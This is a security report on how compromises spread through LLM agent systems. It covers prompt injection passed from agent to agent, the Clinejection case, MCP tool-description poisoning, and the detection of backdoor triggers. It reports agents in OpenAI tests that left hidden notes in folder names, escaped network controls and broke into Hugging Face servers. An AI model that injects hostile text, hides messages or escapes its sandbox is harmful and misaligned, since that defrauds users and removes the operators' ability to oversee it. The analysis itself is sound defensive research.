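*Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) studied teams of robots directed by language models, with one robot compromised at the start. GPT-5.1 had a perfect security score of 100, which measures resistance to hostile prompts, but it still scored 0.62 for infectiousness and 0.77 for obedience once hostile messages were circulating inside the team. GPT-4o had a lower security score, 91.2, and a higher infectiousness score, 0.76. Of these two models, the more resistant one had somewhat less spread, but the security score was a poor measure of how the team would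 behave after hostile messages got in.

To spread, self-copying text must get an agent to remember it and pass it on in a form that works on the next agent. *Mind Viruses* (2026) measured this with agents that work in sessions and keep notes in files for the next session. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its files reflected the text's content and contained directions likely to make the agent spread it further. They let infected agents interact with clean ones and repeated this for each generation. In one example, about 16% of the agents at the third hop became infected.

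If each meeting passes on the infection with probability p, the number of infected agents tends to grow when each one meets more than 1/p others. If p is 16%, that means more than about six. The invoice system is too small for such growth, but it might be possible in a company with hundreds of agents in regular contact. An attacker can still do harm in a small system, because someone who wants one fraudulent payment needs to reach only one agent.

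The spread described in *Mind Viruses* requires agents to meet. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) removed that contact. It simulated groups of 3 to 12 people in settings such as customer support and healthcare, each with a personal assistant that had its own private memory. The assistants could not message each other. They read and wrote documents only when their users asked, and the users exchanged the documents.

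The attack starts with hostile text in one document. An assistant reads it and stores the attacker's goal in its memory, together with an instruction about handling future documents. When its user later asks for an unrelated piece of writing, the assistant includes the hostile material and sends the draft through a web service that the attacker runs. The service inserts a fresh copy of the full hostile text, because assistants summarise and paraphrase what they remember, and a text that depends on memory alone degrades at every hop. When a second user receives the document, the cycle begins again with that user's assistant.

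In larger simulations, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to eight hops. This is the strongest evidence so far that text can carry a compromise a long way through recent models. It shows what a determined attacker can do, because the researchers used an AI agent to refine the prompt separately for each model, with no fixed limit on the search, although they then tested the result on goals and documents it had not been designed for.

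The main experiments also assume that assistants can send documents to an outside service. The researchers justify this by noting that OpenClaw, the agent software they used, can fetch pages from any public site by default, and that agents have escaped network restrictions, as OpenAI's did during a test in 2026. Strict control of outgoing traffic would still remove the service from the attack, which would then have to rely on the assistants' imperfect memories. The assistants had no connections to each other, so restricting such connections would not stop the attack.

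### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain is a security engineer's list of the steps in an attack, which defenders use to find places to interrupt it. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, drew one up for attacks that begin with a prompt and behave like malware, which they call promptware. The life-cycle model follows the component that somebody is defending, whereas the kill chain follows the attacker. It has seven stages:

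1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's input.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do things it would normally refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the model finds out which data, tools and agents it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text survives in the agent's memory or in a document it will read again.
5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
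6. Lateral movement: the attack reaches other agents, users, applications or devices.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, takes money or runs a program.

Attackers can skip or combine the numbered stages. All the later stages depend on initial access, but only command and control also depends on another earlier stage, persistence. In the invoice fraud, the attacker's text enters through an email, moves to the planning agent and causes a payment. The attacker doesn't need to overcome a refusal, because updating a supplier's bank details is routine. Lateral movement is then practically the second step, and a defender who waited for signs of all four stages listed before it would miss it.

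Brodt and colleagues classify lateral movement by the boundary the attack crosses. On a single device, an attack can pass from one agent to another in the same application, or from the agent to other applications. In one demonstration, a calendar invitation led Google Assistant to operate smart-home devices and start covert surveillance through Zoom. One injection can also compromise many systems beyond the device by spreading between users of the same application, as Morris II did, or between different applications that read each other's output.

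They applied the scheme to 36 incidents and studies. Lateral movement appeared in none of the three from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024, and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No case included more than five stages. The sample consists of prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, so the increase partly reflects what researchers chose to demonstrate. The lateral movement category is also broad. Three of the eight recent cases involve an agent misusing permissions it already had, and only two involve attacks that copy themselves.

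The definition of promptware excludes conventional software exploits, which don't start with a prompt. But an attack can start with a prompt and continue by conventional means, as the best-documented case of 2026 seems to have done.

### Clinejection

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an agent to sort the issues, or problem reports, that people submit on GitHub. The agent ran on Claude and could execute commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and its title went straight into the agent's prompt.

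In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan described how an attacker could use an issue title to reach Cline's users. Khan tested the first step on a copy of the project, where Claude Opus 4.5 installed and ran the attacker's software in every attempt. That step alone would not have let an attacker reach users, because the agent that sorted issues could read Cline's code but not change it, and had none of the passwords for publishing releases.

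The sorting job shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. The cache stored software components so that jobs didn't have to download them again. An attacker running commands in the sorting job could fill the cache with junk until GitHub discarded the genuine components, then put altered ones in their place. The nightly job would load these and run the attacker's code where it could reach the publishing tokens. Those tokens could publish the main version of Cline as well as the test version.

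Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published the findings on 9 February. Cline's *Post-mortem* confirms the mechanism. Within half an hour of publication, the company removed the sorting agent and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, a public software registry. The management page it checked showed no active tokens. On 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program, on users' computers. The altered version was available for about eight hours. Cline found no other unauthorised release and no theft of user data.

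How the intruder got in is less certain. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, with traces typical of a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had published earlier. Khan considers the sorting agent the most obvious entry point but says this is unclear. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a later reconstruction, states more definitely that somebody found Khan's public test before the announcement and used the same flaw in the sorting agent.

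Schneider cites Clinejection as an example of movement through delegated authority without stolen credentials. This fits the first step, in which a stranger's text got the agent to run commands, but the later steps were conventional and depended on stolen tokens. The nightly job loaded software from a shared cache, so compromising it required no prompt injection. Reviewing the sorting agent's permissions would have shown that it had no right to publish releases, but would not have revealed the route through the cache.

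### The invoice system as a graph

One way to find such indirect routes is to draw the system as a directed graph, with a point for each component and an arrow wherever a compromise could pass from one to another. Triedman and colleagues define a multi-agent system as a directed graph with agents as the points. For the invoice system, the shared memory and the payment server need points too.

Suppose an attacker has already compromised the mail-reading agent. Each arrow has a probability that the compromise passes along it. These numbers are invented:

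| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mail-reading agent | Planning agent | 0.5 |
| Mail-reading agent | Shared memory | 0.5 |
| Shared memory | Planning agent | 0.4 |
| Planning agent | Payment server | 0.3 |

For the payment server, "compromise" means that it carries out a payment the attacker wants, even though its software is intact.

The attacker can reach the planning agent directly or through the shared memory. The route through memory needs two successes, so its probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The planning agent escapes only if both routes fail:

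P(both fail) = (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

P(planning agent compromised) = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6

P(payment server compromised) = 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

Although the mail-reading agent cannot call the payment server, in this example its compromise leads to a fraudulent payment 18% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the arrows succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful because both routes end at the same model and may carry the same words. A planning agent that ignores an instruction in a message will probably ignore it in a note as well. If the note worked only when the message also worked, the second route would add nothing, and the probabilities would fall to 0.5 for the planning agent and 0.15 for the payment server. If the two routes never worked on the same occasion, the probabilities would rise to 0.7 and 0.21.

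The result also covers only one attempt. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one fraudulent payment would be 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%. Real attempts would not be independent, because an attacker can change the wording after each failure and staff may notice earlier attempts.

Choosing the numbers to put on the arrows is harder. An engineer can check whether a factory password works on a camera, but the probability that a planning agent follows a note depends on how the note is worded. In the experiments by Triedman and colleagues, the same kinds of agent team almost never ran the hostile program when the attack used older injection templates, but ran it about half the time when the attack used a false error message. A company that had tested its planning agent only with the older templates would have put a probability close to zero on that arrow.

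## Where does the comparison with IoT devices break down?

A thermostat measures the temperature, switches the heating on and off, and exchanges a few kinds of message with its maker's server. The maker can list those connections before selling the device, and a network can block all others. Manufacturers publish these lists in a machine-readable form, as MUD profiles. Lear and colleagues justify this approach by arguing that a device made for one purpose has, by definition, no other intended uses, and that few uses tend to produce few patterns of communication. They also assume that manufacturers, for economic reasons, build only what the purpose requires.

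Researchers have produced such lists for real products. *Semantic Matching of Behavioral Primitives for MUD-Based IoT Device Identification* (2026) uses a public set of profiles for 28 connected devices, in which a typical rule allows the device to contact one named online service on one port. Without the repetitive formatting, the average profile is 933 tokens long, roughly a page or two of text. *From Source Code to Network Profile* (2026) presents a program that writes profiles from a device's source code. This can work because the code largely determines what the device contacts. The code around an agent determines much less, because the model chooses many of the agent's actions while it runs.

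### A MUD profile for the planning agent

The planning agent in the invoice system looks like a fairly good candidate for a profile, since it has one job and four neighbours. An engineer who tried to write one might get this far:

| Rule | Can the engineer write it? |
|---|---|
| Exchange messages with the mail-reading agent | Yes |
| Read and write notes in the shared memory | Yes |
| Call the database server to read and change supplier records | Yes |
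| Call the payment server, with a person's approval above €10,000 | Yes, although a MUD profile covers only the connection and the server must enforce the limit |
| Refuse every other connection | Yes, until a task needs another one |
| Pay only genuine invoices | In part: the server can require a matching purchase order, but a forged order would match too |
| Change a supplier's bank details only if the supplier has changed banks | No: the system has no record of that fact |
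| Treat notes as information, never as instructions | No: the model reads both as text |

The first five rules are worth having because they would, for example, stop the planning agent from sending the supplier database to a stranger's website. But they would not stop the invoice fraud, which complies with all five.

Neither a light bulb's profile nor the planning agent's examines the contents of permitted messages. The bulb's profile still gives better protection, because the bulb's program can do little with a message except change the light, while the planning agent can turn a permitted message into any action its tools allow.

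Tool servers are easier to describe than components that contain a model, because most tool servers run ordinary code. *AgentBound* (2025) gives each MCP server a manifest that lists what it may do, such as writing files or running commands, and denies everything else by default.

### Envelope and content

Every message in the invoice system has an envelope and content. The envelope is the part an ordinary program can check against fixed rules: the network address, the credential, the tool's name, and the names and types of the arguments. The content is the free text, whose effect depends on how a model interprets it.

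The structure of an MCP message is quite strict. The current specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends tool names of 1 to 128 characters, using only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. Each tool comes with a schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts. The payment server can therefore reject a call that lacks an amount or has a word where the number should be, whether a model, a person or a script wrote it.

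One of the specification's sample tools shows the limit of this kind of checking. It runs database commands and takes two arguments, a region and a query. The developer can have the region copied into a header, as the tool's name already is, so that a gateway can also refuse calls to the wrong region. The schema defines the query only as a string, like the region, even though a query could contain a command to delete a table. A database engineer can still check the query against the grammar of the database language, but there is no comparable grammar for a note that one agent writes to another.

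Free text also reaches the model through tool descriptions, results and error messages. A server can publish a schema for its results, and clients should then check the results against it, but the schema covers only the structured part. The Model Context Protocol recommends that servers also return the same data as plain text for older clients, so a hostile server could send a valid structured result with a different message in the text.

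Zhao, Pang and Zhang (2026), engineers at China Unicom, accept this limit in *Agent Gateway Policy Control Model*, their draft rules for gateways that handle agents' traffic. They explicitly exclude an agent's reasoning, prompts and memory from the rules. The gateway makes decisions using information such as the agent's identifier, its group and the class of task.

### Valid form, hostile meaning

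Language-theoretic security (LangSec), a school of security research, makes the limit more precise. LangSec's *The View from the Tower of Babel* explains that a programmer should treat all valid inputs as a formal language and write a recogniser, a piece of code that accepts the sentences of that language and rejects everything else. The LangSec slogan is "Full Recognition Before Processing!", because an attacker can exploit a program that starts acting on an input before checking all of it.

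A thermostat might accept a language this small:

command = "STATUS", or "SET" followed by a temperature

temperature = a whole number from 5 to 30

The device's command language has 27 valid messages, one status request and 26 temperature settings, so an engineer could test every one. Somebody could still send a valid but unwanted command, such as "SET 30" in July, but the engineer knows the worst that any accepted message can do.

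A payment call can have a grammar too. The server can require an amount, a currency and an account number, and many account numbers contain check digits that catch typing errors. The fraudster's account number passes these checks because it belongs to a real account. Somebody would have to phone the supplier, on a number the company already had, to find out whose account it is.

An attacker may not need to issue an instruction at all. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe a paper-review agent that reads a submission containing the claim that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field. The sentence gives no order and triggers no forbidden tool call, but it may raise the score. They call this judgment manipulation and define its absence as

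J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where q is the user's request, d is the material the agent has to read, δ is text that an attacker adds to it, and J is the agent's decision. The equation must hold for every addition that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it would not change the answer of somebody who reasoned correctly.

This is a good definition of what the company wants, but it is hard to turn into a test. If a supplier has changed banks, a remark saying so changes the correct answer, and the planning agent should act on it. If the remark is false, the agent should ignore the same words, because the old account is still correct. Whether the equation applies therefore depends on a fact that is not in the text.

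IoT devices have a version of this problem, since a compromised sensor can send a heating system a false temperature in a correctly formatted message. But a false sentence can mislead an agent about almost anything, including what its job is, rather than just the temperature.

### Data and instructions in one channel

In *LangSec revisited*, Poll (2018) distinguishes two ways in which input causes harm. A processing flaw is a bug in the program that reads the input. A forwarding flaw arises when one program passes input to another, which reads it as its developers intended. SQL injection is a forwarding flaw because the database correctly runs a command that the application should never have passed to it.

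Poll wrote before the term "prompt injection" existed, but the invoice fraud fits the description of a forwarding flaw. The mail-reading agent forwards a stranger's words, and the planning agent reads them like any other input. According to Poll, nearly all LangSec research had focused on processing flaws, so the field's best-developed tools address the less relevant problem.

Engineers can define database injection exactly. The database turns each query into a parse tree, a representation of its grammatical structure. In a search for one supplier, the name should take up a single place in that tree. If somebody types a "name" that adds a second condition to the search, the tree gains an extra branch. Poll describes an early defence that traced users' input through a program and looked for such changes to the tree. Sending the query and the data separately works better, because the query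 then has a fixed slot for the name.

David C warns that a language model does not separate instructions from data. An engineer therefore has no change in structure to check for, and no data-only field that will stop the model from treating the invoice's text as instructions.

Programmers also protect databases by escaping, or marking characters such as quotation marks so that the database treats them as ordinary text. The Model Context Protocol likewise requires servers to sanitise their tools' output. Poll explains that the right escaping depends on which program will read the text, and a model has no fixed set of special characters to escape. An attacker's request can be an ordinary sentence, such as "Please update the bank details". Blocking known phrases does not help much either, because an attacker can reword the request in endless ways, as David C points out.

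LANGSEC researchers warn that full recognition of a complex input language may be undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. Notes to the planning agent pose a more basic problem, because nobody has precisely defined which notes will not mislead a model, and only a precisely defined problem can be undecidable. The organisers of the 2026 LangSec workshop regard ambiguity in a message format as insecurity in itself, and by that standard English is a very insecure format. Yet people buy the agent because it can handle input with no fixed format, such as an invoice in a layout that no programmer anticipated.

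### Behaviour that changes with the task

The planning agent usually checks invoices and orders payments. Then the finance director asks it to summarise the year's spending by supplier, so it reads every record in the database. Without that request, the same behaviour would have looked like theft. Later, the agent needs to email a reminder about an overdue refund, but the profile does not include an outgoing mail tool.

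*Campus Agent Identification and Scope-Down Access Control* (Shang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between agents and traditional authorisation, which assumes stable applications directed by people. An agent chains actions across several systems, often without continuous supervision. A permanent profile has to allow everything that any of the agent's tasks may need. If the planning agent had 12 tools and each task used three, nine unnecessary tools would be open to an attacker during every task. Issuing a new profile for each task would remove that access, but a person or a system would then have to read the task and decide correctly what it needs.

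Devices change too, through software updates, but the manufacturer makes those changes and knows about them beforehand, and a network can fetch a revised MUD profile. An agent may change its plan within a single task, often because it is working properly. Under the Model Context Protocol, a client should pass a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again, and a server may change its list of tools while clients are connected.

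### Closed paths

A thermostat that cannot reach its server will usually retry the same address or give up, but an agent may look for another way to finish its task, even if no attacker has prompted it to.

This happened during security tests in 2026 that ended with a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had placed agents in isolated environments and let them fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. In May, some agents began leaving notes for one another in files on that service. By early July, agents had gained administrator rights over it, and their activity had stopped it working. OpenAI took the compromised installation offline, removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable paths and limited the kinds of request agents could make.

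The tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents found that they could leave notes in folder names instead of in files. These agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board existed. On 9 July, the network's outbound controls blocked one agent from accessing the internet, but the agent got around them through a flaw in Artifactory. Over the following days, agents used exposed credentials and further flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

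The folder names also show that the boundary between envelope and content isn't fixed. A folder name is part of the envelope, and a program can check its length and characters, but an agent can still spell out a message in it. An MCP tool name can be up to 128 characters long, which is enough for a short sentence with underscores between the words.

The conditions were unusual. OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the tests rewarded breaking into software. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes, so many of the agents were probably looking for a way round tasks they could not solve. In a later test, OpenAI found that its production set-up could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An invoice agent in ordinary use is much less likely to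 behave this way. But an engineer who blocks one connection should not assume that the agent will stop, as a thermostat would.

### A new class of lateral movement?

Practitioners disagree about how new lateral movement through agents is. Schneider, a security consultant, argues that lateral movement used to depend on network connections or stolen identities, and that agents have added a third kind. In Schneider's account, the attacker never touches the agent's token but changes what the agent, its rightful holder, decides to do. This is Schneider's answer to the objection that the token is an identity, so misusing it is ordinary identity abuse.

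In one demonstration Schneider cites, researchers put instructions in a cloud server's descriptive tags, which few people think of as input. An agent meant to fix security problems read the tags and called tools outside its intended scope. In another staged case, the instructions were in the comment field of a customer's order.

Others emphasise continuity. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication remain vital. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things* summarises a panel on the same incident, in which Joshua Wright, who teaches at SANS, found no new technique in the attack. It combined a sandbox escape, privilege escalation, lateral movement and stolen credentials. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance identified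 one new behaviour, swarming, in which many agents attack many places at once.

The two positions are largely compatible because they describe different events. At Hugging Face, agents exploited software flaws and used exposed credentials. These are conventional routes, so we can't tell from that incident whether attacks through an agent's own permissions deserve a separate category. The incident did include some movement through text, since OpenAI lists messages that drew other agents away from their goals among the causes. The remedies also overlap. Schneider recommends segmentation and least privilege, and advises that no single agent should connect an untrusted source to a powerful tool.

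The claim that this is a wholly new class of attack is harder to defend. Fraudsters were persuading human clerks to change suppliers' bank details long before companies had AI agents, and they didn't need the clerks' passwords. Poll traces injection back to the 1950s, when callers played tones down a telephone line that the exchange treated as control signals. Schneider also puts the agent attack in an established category, the confused-deputy attack. The difference is that companies now place agents that can be confused in this way between previously unconnected systems, where they can act at any hour without a colleague noticing.

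Experts disagree about how urgent the response should be. OpenAI describes the incident as "a critical shift in the security landscape" and calls for urgent upgrades. Wright judged the attack well short of what the best human intruders can do, and another panellist, Ciaran Martin, called the incident a failure of testing and containment and warned against making strategy in a panic. The SANS Institute acknowledges that its panel disagreed on how much the incident changes.

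In the invoice system, the fundamentals of least privilege and segmentation determine which calls the planning agent can make. They matter more with agents than with devices because a model is so easily confused. However, they cannot determine whether a particular permitted call is the right one, and Schneider's warning holds on that point.

### Were IoT devices ever so orderly?

A critic could fairly object that the thermostat is too convenient an example. Salayma describes an IoT full of mobile devices that join and leave networks, devices that the operator does not control, and devices that increasingly learn and make decisions. Lear and colleagues exclude some single-purpose devices from their scheme because even these may communicate too broadly for a profile. If many devices never fitted the model, the fact that agents don't fit it either does little to distinguish them from IoT devices.

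The objection is partly right, but variety across a network is different from variety within one component. A hospital with a thousand kinds of device may need a thousand profiles, but each can still be short. When a device joins or leaves, the operator has to apply or remove a profile without changing its contents. The planning agent is difficult to profile because a single component needs different permissions from one task to the next.

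Devices that learn and decide are a better counterexample. A smart speaker that orders goods takes spoken requests from anyone in the room, and its maker cannot list every sentence it may hear. It has more in common with the planning agent than with a light bulb. An agent can also be made more like a simple device. A company could restrict the mail-reading agent to sending three typed fields (a supplier number, an amount and an account number), so that the planning agent would never see the remark about the change of banks. The account number could still be false, but the message could no longer contain instructions for the planning agent.

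## Can agents and tool servers be vetted before they join?

The company in the invoice example might add an outside tool server that checks suppliers' bank details against a reference database to catch false account numbers. Before connecting it, an engineer would want to know who made the server, whether anyone has altered it, and what it does. Cryptography can largely answer the first two questions, but it can't prove that the server does only what its maker claims.

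### What each check proves

An authenticated identity shows that somebody controls a particular account, domain or key. According to Errico and colleagues, the official MCP registry requires publishers to prove that they own a GitHub repository or a domain, but nobody reviews their code or scans it for malware. Identity checks like this can expose an impostor, but not a dishonest publisher who uses a real name.

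A publisher creates a digital signature by signing a file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the file hasn't changed since. The signature is still valid if the publisher signed malicious code, or if an intruder took over the system that signs releases. A provenance attestation, a signed record of the source code and build process behind a package, makes some of these intrusions easier to spot. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that both safeguards are largely absent from the MCP ecosystem.

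Pinning means accepting only one exact version of a program, preferably identified by its hash, because different code can carry the same version number. It keeps out unexpected changes, including security fixes, but doesn't help if the pinned version was bad from the start. Pinning also works poorly for a remote server, because the customer never receives the program and can hash only the tool definitions that the server sends.

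Remote attestation, which some IoT devices already support, can fill part of that gap. It uses a protected chip in the remote machine to give the customer good evidence of which program the machine loaded. The customer still needs a reason to trust that program and any other services it calls.

A reviewer can also read the tool descriptions, but these may not match the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, 2026) compared the two for tools from 2,214 servers. They prompted a language model to confirm that each description matched the code and, separately, to look for a mismatch, because the wording of the prompt biased the answer. Another prompt settled any disagreement. They found mismatches in 9.93% of tools, and 35% of servers had at least one such tool.

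Many of the mismatches were exaggerated claims about what a tool could do, which carelessness can explain, but others matter more for security. One trading tool was described as requiring the user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders immediately. Another was described as converting PDF files on the user's own computer, but it uploaded them to an outside service. A reviewer who read only the descriptions would have approved both tools.

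### Poisoned descriptions

In tool-description poisoning, an attacker hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. The attack can work even if the agent never calls the tool, because the model reads the descriptions of all available tools when it chooses between them. According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computer and only has to publish a server that the victim installs. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) adds that attackers can use characters that are invisible to a human reviewer.

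In June 2026, Microsoft's incident-response team described how such an attack could work in a finance department. The department's agent answers analysts' questions about suppliers and can access supplier records, email, and a third-party server that validates bank details. The manager responsible for the service reviews and approves the third-party server without a separate security review.

Later, a developer updates that server. The tool's name and user-facing summary stay the same, but the description now tells the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to its next call, supposedly to help detect fraud. If the company's settings don't require a new approval, the change takes effect at once. An analyst then asks a routine question. The agent collects the invoices using the analyst's own permissions and sends the summary to the approved tool along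 with the request. The server returns a plausible answer and passes the invoice data to the attacker.

Microsoft presents this as an attack pattern and names no victim, but reports that attackers used the underlying techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026. It advises reviewing a changed tool description as carefully as a change to the agent's standing instructions, since the model reads both.

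This is the time-of-check to time-of-use problem that Salayma described for IoT devices. It is more severe here because the operator of a remote server can change a description at any time. According to *MCPThreatHive*, the protocol has no built-in way to pin a description to its approved wording.

Such changes are common. Kraishan collected the whole official registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. For 40.6% of these servers, the description or destination had changed at least once while the identifiers stayed the same. The remote address of 370 servers had moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. The registry doesn't record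 tool definitions, so the change in Microsoft's example would not appear in it.

### The postmark-mcp release

The unofficial Postmark server that copied users' emails to its developer shows how the checks perform against a real attack. Koi, the security company that discovered it in September 2025, says the developer took the code of Postmark's genuine server from a public repository and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Fifteen versions worked as expected before version 1.0.16 added one line that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every email. An entry in a public database of malicious packages, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), confirms the version and the method.

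ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so the fifteen clean versions spanned about two days. These dates cast doubt on the claim by Koi, which sells a product for screening such packages, that the tool had become part of developers' daily work. Koi's estimate that the malicious release affected 300 organisations is a guess, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that a fifth of them were in active use.

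Verifying the developer's identity would not have helped, because the developer used a real name and had a credible history of other projects. Asking Postmark would have helped, since the company told The Stack (*Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third party*) that it had nothing to do with the package and had not yet published its own server on npm. Pinning version 1.0.15 would also have kept out the extra line of code. Requiring a signature would not have kept it out, because the developer could have signed the malicious version too. Reading the tool descriptions would not have revealed the change, which was in the code.

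### Scans of public servers

Scanning can reveal flaws that identity checks miss, and researchers scanned public MCP servers on a large scale in 2026. Kraishan searched source code for 31 patterns associated with security problems. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, sent test requests to servers running on the public internet. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, combined a language model with conventional code analysis. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, examined how reliable existing scanners are.

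| Study | Sample | Flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Source code of 14,353 servers | 11.1% of servers had a high-severity finding; none had a poisoned description | 56% of checked findings were real; about 7.6% of servers after correction |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | 9.2% for command injection; 11.4% for tool poisoning | False-positive rate not measured; 68 vulnerabilities confirmed by hand |
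| Zha and colleagues | Source code of 10,121 servers | 27,123 reports | 124 of 150 checked reports were real (83%) |
| Chen and colleagues | Collection of 64,611 servers | 96.89% of servers called risky by existing scanners | Under half of the sampled alerts were real |

The most common serious flaws are conventional. In Kraishan's corrected figures, 6.8% of servers were exposed to the network without proper authentication, while only 0.18% had a command-injection flaw, which lets an attacker insert operating-system commands into a tool's input. Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard system for granting limited access, though some of these used other credentials, such as API keys. In the one scan for which Padilla gives the number, 106 of 464 servers offered their tools without requiring any credential.

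The figures for poisoned descriptions are harder to reconcile. Kraishan found none in 14,353 servers, while Padilla flagged 47 of 414. They sampled different populations, and Padilla's broader category includes servers whose tool definitions changed without notice between two requests, which may be innocent. Kraishan's patterns would miss disguised instructions. The evidence suggests that crude poisoning is rare in the official registry, but it doesn't give a reliable rate for poisoning in general.

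Ordinary descriptions can also look suspicious. In a small test of 33 servers for *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt reviewed eight alerts for prompt injection and found that normal instructions, such as "You MUST call this function first", had triggered all eight. Scanners miss real attacks too. In a trial described in *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), one scanner, mcp-scan, caught only four of 120 deliberately malicious servers. It may have improved since, but at the time a clean result was very weak evidence of safety.

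Even an accurate scan of each tool can miss what several tools do together. Zha and colleagues give the example of a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones. An attacker can use the first tool to write a blocked command into a file and the second to run the file. They confirmed 19 such combinations in their sample, and the last tool did not cause the harm on its own in any of them. The invoice fraud relies on a similar combination across two servers, one for changing the supplier's record and one for paying.

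### Why a model is harder to certify than firmware

A hash can prove that a model's weights are the ones the company tested, but it can't show how the model will behave on untested text. A firmware hash has the same limit, and certifiers already struggle to agree on what to test in IoT devices. But engineers can at least trace a device's behaviour in its source code, which nobody can do with a large model's weights.

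Testing is a poor substitute if somebody has trained the model to misbehave only under a rare condition. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, explains that such a trigger could be a combination of ordinary words, a date, or the presence of a particular tool. Suppose a planning agent misbehaves only when three particular words appear in the same invoice, and the words come from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible combinations is

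(10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998) / 6 ≈ 167 billion.

At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take more than five years. The tester would also have to notice the misbehaviour, and *SilentCall* (2026) describes models that make a hidden tool call while giving the user the usual answer. General benchmarks don't reveal the problem either. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), models with implanted tool misuse scored less than 1% below the originals on a standard test of conversation.

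Matsuoka argues that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify it for use in another system, because a trigger can depend on the surrounding tools and memory. A company that rents its model from a provider also cannot hash or inspect the weights, so it has to rely on the provider's controls and its own tests.

### Searching for implanted behaviour

When the weights are available, detectors can look for traces of tampering. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. Tampered models tend to memorise the examples used to tamper with them, so the scanner first prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then tests pieces of those fragments for two signs of a trigger. The model's attention settles on the piece almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes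 much less varied. The scanner often doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because partial versions may also work.

Matsuoka reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 tampered models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is encouraging, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and says the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, so an agent that falsified a different invoice each time would be harder to catch.

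Triggers based on meaning instead of exact wording also leave fewer traces. For one such trigger, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found a hint of the implant in only one of 512 freely generated texts. Its proposed method looks for phrases related to the trigger. On a model that responded to a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of these phrases set off the hidden behaviour, so they would give an investigator a useful clue but not proof.

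Another approach, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), examines how later training changed a model's weights. It flagged every tampered model in the study, all of which were small. It also flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a lower learning rate. Adjusting for the size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. A company screening a model with an unfamiliar training history could have a similar problem and not know what to adjust for.

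Researchers planted most of the hidden behaviour in these studies themselves, so the detection rates may not carry over to a real attacker's model. Real cases also seem to be rare or well hidden. Matsuoka found no public report up to August 2026 of a dormant implant leading to coordinated destruction by many agents. It seems reasonable for the invoice company to scan an open-weight model before use, but a clean scan doesn't seem a good reason to give the model more authority.

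### Admitting a new tool server

The company could admit the bank-details server in seven steps:

1. Name an employee who is responsible for the server, and write down which tools the planning agent needs from it. Disable the rest.
2. Confirm the publisher through an independent route, such as a phone number from an existing contract. A registry entry or a large number of stars is not enough. Kraishan found practically no correlation between a server's stars and its security findings.
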